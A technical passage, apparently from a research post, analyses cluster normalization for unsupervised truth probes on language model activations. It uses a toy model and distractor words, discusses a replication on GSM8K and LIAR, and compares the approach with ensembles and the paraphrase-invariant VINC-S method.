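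The truth of a text is the exclusive-or of the inserted answer and the correct one, and the correct answer, like the appended word, is the same for both texts of a pair. Clustering by the correct answer therefore removes truth, just as clustering by the appended word removes the combined feature. If every question in a cluster has the correct answer "Yes", truth and the inserted answer are the same feature within that cluster, and subtracting the mean for each inserted answer removes both.

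Suppose the toy model also encodes the correct answer in both texts of a pair. The table shows what remains of truth and the combined feature in the "Yes" texts, depending on what the clusters follow. The coordinate for the inserted answer is zero in every case.

| Clusters follow | Cats (Yes, banana) | Snow (Yes, shed) | Paris (No, banana) | Ice (No, shed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (one cluster) | (1, 2) | (1, −2) | (−1, 2) | (−1, −2) |
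| The word | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) |
| The correct answer | (0, 2) | (0, −2) | (0, 2) | (0, −2) |
| Both | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

If the clusters follow the correct answer, cluster normalization deletes truth and keeps the distractor, which is the opposite of what it should do. With four clusters, one for each combination of word and correct answer, it deletes everything, and the probe can only fit noise. Rescaling then makes this worse, because dividing by a small standard deviation enlarges the remaining noise.

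Laurito and colleagues' derivation excludes this case by assuming that the sign of the truth feature alternates evenly across the questions, so that its average is zero. For cluster normalization, the sign must alternate evenly within each cluster, which fails if the clusters are at all related to the correct answer. The researchers come close to saying so in their list of limitations, where they write that the method relies on the average of each pair containing no information related to knowledge, that this seems to hold in practice, and that it may need further investigation.

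Some evidence suggests that it does not always hold. Schouten and Bloem applied their eigenvalue method to Llama-2-7b, using statements about which country a city is in, with and without a negation. The leading direction separated true statements from false ones. The second separated them by whether the statement without the negation was true, and the third by whether the statement contained a negation. If one treats "the city is in this country" and "the city is not in this country" as a contrast pair, the truth of the unnegated statement corresponds to the correct answer. It is the same for both members, and the model encodes it along a separate direction, so the average of the pair should contain it.

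A clustering algorithm might not pick it up, because the averages also contain everything else the two texts share, such as the name of the city. IMDb is more worrying because both texts contain the same review and the correct answer is its sentiment, which is among the most obvious things a language model could represent about a film review.

The IMDb experiments show that complete deletion did not happen on Mistral-7B. If each cluster had contained only positive or only negative reviews, accuracy should have fallen to about chance, but it rose to 77% and 81%. Partial deletion is harder to rule out, and it could be one reason the label-free probes stayed well below 94%. The researchers could check this by using the dataset's labels to count the positive reviews in each cluster, but they do not report such a count. A user without labels cannot make this check.

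Normalizing within small clusters weakens truth slightly, even when the clusters are unrelated to the correct answer. In a cluster of five questions from a balanced dataset, there is a one in sixteen chance that all five have the same correct answer, in which case normalization removes truth from that cluster entirely. On average, clusters of size $m$ keep $1 - 1/m$ of the variance of truth, which is 80% for five questions and 95% for twenty.

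### When the distractor correlates with the correct answer

In all these experiments, the researchers assigned the distractor at random, so it was unrelated to the correct answer. Features in real data are often correlated with it. Suppose "banana" appears mostly on questions whose correct answer is "Yes" and "shed" mostly on the others, while both words and both answers remain equally common overall. Let $a$ be the share of questions that follow this pattern.

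Clustering by the word now produces unbalanced clusters. In the "banana" cluster, the correct answer is "Yes" for a share $a$ of the questions, and in the "shed" cluster for a share $1 - a$. The earlier formula for the variance left after centering, $4r(1-r)$ for a gap of 1, gives the same value in both clusters:

$$\text{remaining variance of truth} = 4a(1 - a)$$

| Word matches the correct answer | Accuracy of a probe that reports the word | Variance of truth left after clustering |
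|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 50% | 1.00 |
| 70% | 70% | 0.84 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.36 |
| 99% | 99% | 0.04 |
| 100% | 100% | 0 |

Cluster normalization can still help when following the word gives the right answer to 90% of the questions. In the toy model, CRC-TPC follows the word under ordinary normalization, so it gets the other 10% wrong. Clustering removes the combined feature and leaves truth as the only feature, so the probe gets every question right.

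The result changes if the activations contain another contrastive feature that the clusters do not follow. Say it has a gap of 0.7, which gives it a variance of 0.49, and no connection with the correct answer. Before clustering, it was less salient than truth. Afterwards it is more salient, because the variance of truth has fallen to 0.36, and CRC-TPC selects it. Accuracy then drops from 90% to 50%. (Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation would restore the variance of truth here, but only because truth has a coordinate to itself.)

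At 100% correlation, the word and the correct answer divide the questions in the same way, so clustering removes both truth and the combined feature. A probe trained after clustering then has only noise to learn from, whereas an ordinary probe would have been right about every question as long as the pattern held, even though it relied mostly on the word.

The same conflict arises in concept erasure. Laurito and colleagues mention that unknown distractors may be correlated with the target, but they don't test this. It would be easy to test by appending the random words so that they match the sentiment of 70%, 90% or 99% of the reviews, and comparing the two kinds of normalization at each level.

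### Beliefs that the model attributes to others

Laurito and colleagues state that their method does not distinguish a model's knowledge from its output when it simulates someone else. They base this on the CommonClaim results, where accuracy depended on the instructions whether or not they normalized by cluster.

The toy model suggests that popular beliefs pose a further difficulty. Suppose the answer most people would give is correct for 90% of the questions. If the clusters do not follow this answer, its combination with the inserted answer survives normalization and can still mislead the probe. If the clusters do follow it, normalization removes the popular belief but also removes 64% of the variance of truth, and this share grows as the popular answer becomes more accurate.

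### A test by other researchers

Canavan and colleagues tried cluster normalization in 2026 on Llama 3.1 8B, using GSM8K mathematics problems. Each prompt contained a problem, one correct and one incorrect response, and a claim that the first response was better. It also included a remark that a professor had given a particular answer, which matched one of the two responses at random. This remark lowered the accuracy of most methods in the study by more than 10 percentage points. Changing the punctuation of one response lowered the accuracy of most methods by less than 5 points, and changing its tense lowered it by less than 2.

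Cluster normalization did not appreciably improve either CCS or CRC-TPC on the problems with the professor's remark. The researchers tested it on only this one of their datasets, so the result is limited, but this appears to be the only independent test.

One possible reason is that the professor's remark does not produce compact clusters. In the random-word test, the probe detected one of two words. Here the professor gives a different number for every problem, and the relevant feature is which response agrees with it. The model may represent this agreement clearly enough to mislead a probe, while the pair averages still differ mainly in the problems' subject and wording. HDBSCAN would then find other groups or none. Canavan and colleagues don't describe the clusters, so this explanation is untested.

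LIAR, another of their datasets, would be a fairer test. It contains statements from the fact-checking website PolitiFact, with uncorrelated labels for factual correctness and political leaning. With a prompt about whether a statement was factually correct, the predictions of nearly all the methods matched its political leaning better than its factual correctness. Political leaning is a natural distractor that both texts of a pair share, and clustering by it would not remove the truth signal because the two are uncorrelated.

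### Keeping several directions instead of deleting one

The only methods in the study that followed factual correctness more than political leaning on LIAR were ensembles that combine the scores of the first 128 or 256 principal components of the differences. One version chooses the weights by consensus, adding the components one at a time and reversing the sign of any that disagrees with the current ensemble on most of the training questions. Another gives more weight to components that do well on an easy labeled dataset of statements that one number is larger than another.

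These ensembles don't have to identify the distractor and don't delete anything, but they were not reliable. On Civil Comments, a dataset of comments from news sites, the task was to predict whether a comment was sexually explicit. The ensembles' predictions matched the toxicity labels about as well as they matched the labels for sexually explicit content, or better. The same was true of every other method except one based on repeated prompting. Rescaling the components to keep the most salient ones from dominating worsened performance on the GSM8K problems.

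Schouten and Bloem also keep several directions. They say they aim to find all the contrastive features, whereas cluster normalization tries to eliminate the irrelevant ones. Keeping every direction avoids the risk of deleting the one that represents truth, but someone still has to decide which one that is.

### Rewriting the question

A different way to remove a distractor is to vary it while keeping the question the same. EleutherAI proposed a method of this kind in 2024, called VINC-S, for "variance, invariance, negative covariance, and supervision". It extends CRC-TPC with an invariance term, which requires several paraphrases of every question and penalizes a direction if the projections differ between them:

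$$L_{\text{inv}}(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\mathrm{Var}_j\big(\theta^\top\phi(x_{ij}^+)\big) + \mathrm{Var}_j\big(\theta^\top\phi(x_{ij}^-)\big)\Big]$$

Here $x_{ij}^+$ is the "Yes" text of the $j$-th paraphrase of question $i$, and the variance is across the paraphrases of a single question. The method computes the variance and covariance terms from the average activation of each set of paraphrases. The optional supervision term favors a direction that separates the mean activations of known true and false texts. The weighted sum of all the terms has an exact solution, as Schouten and Bloem's objectives do. EleutherAI also uses the eraser from *LEACE* to remove linear information about which answer the text contains and which paraphrase it is.

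The toy model shows how this could help with the appended words. If "Are cats mammals?" appears once with "banana" and once with "shed", the "Yes" texts are (3, 1, 2) and (3, 1, −2), which average to (3, 1, 0). This cancels the combined feature, and any direction that relies on it also incurs a penalty, since the feature's variance between the two versions is 4. Truth incurs no penalty because it has the same value in both versions. Unlike clustering, this method works however strongly the words correlated with the correct answer in the original data, because every question now appears with both words.

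The drawback is that someone has to know what to vary. Paraphrases that change only the wording don't vary the professor's remark or a statement's political leaning or sentiment. Any faithful paraphrase of a question also keeps the same popular answer.

EleutherAI's experiments did not include planted words, so they did not test this use. In the comparison with "Alice" and "Bob" questions, a probe that used only the supervision term reached an AUROC of 0.63, slightly below the best settings' 0.648. EleutherAI concludes that paraphrase invariance "might be slightly useful". It considers the idea more promising for future, more capable models, but cites a 2023 study of stronger models learning from weaker ones in which paraphrase invariance did not help.
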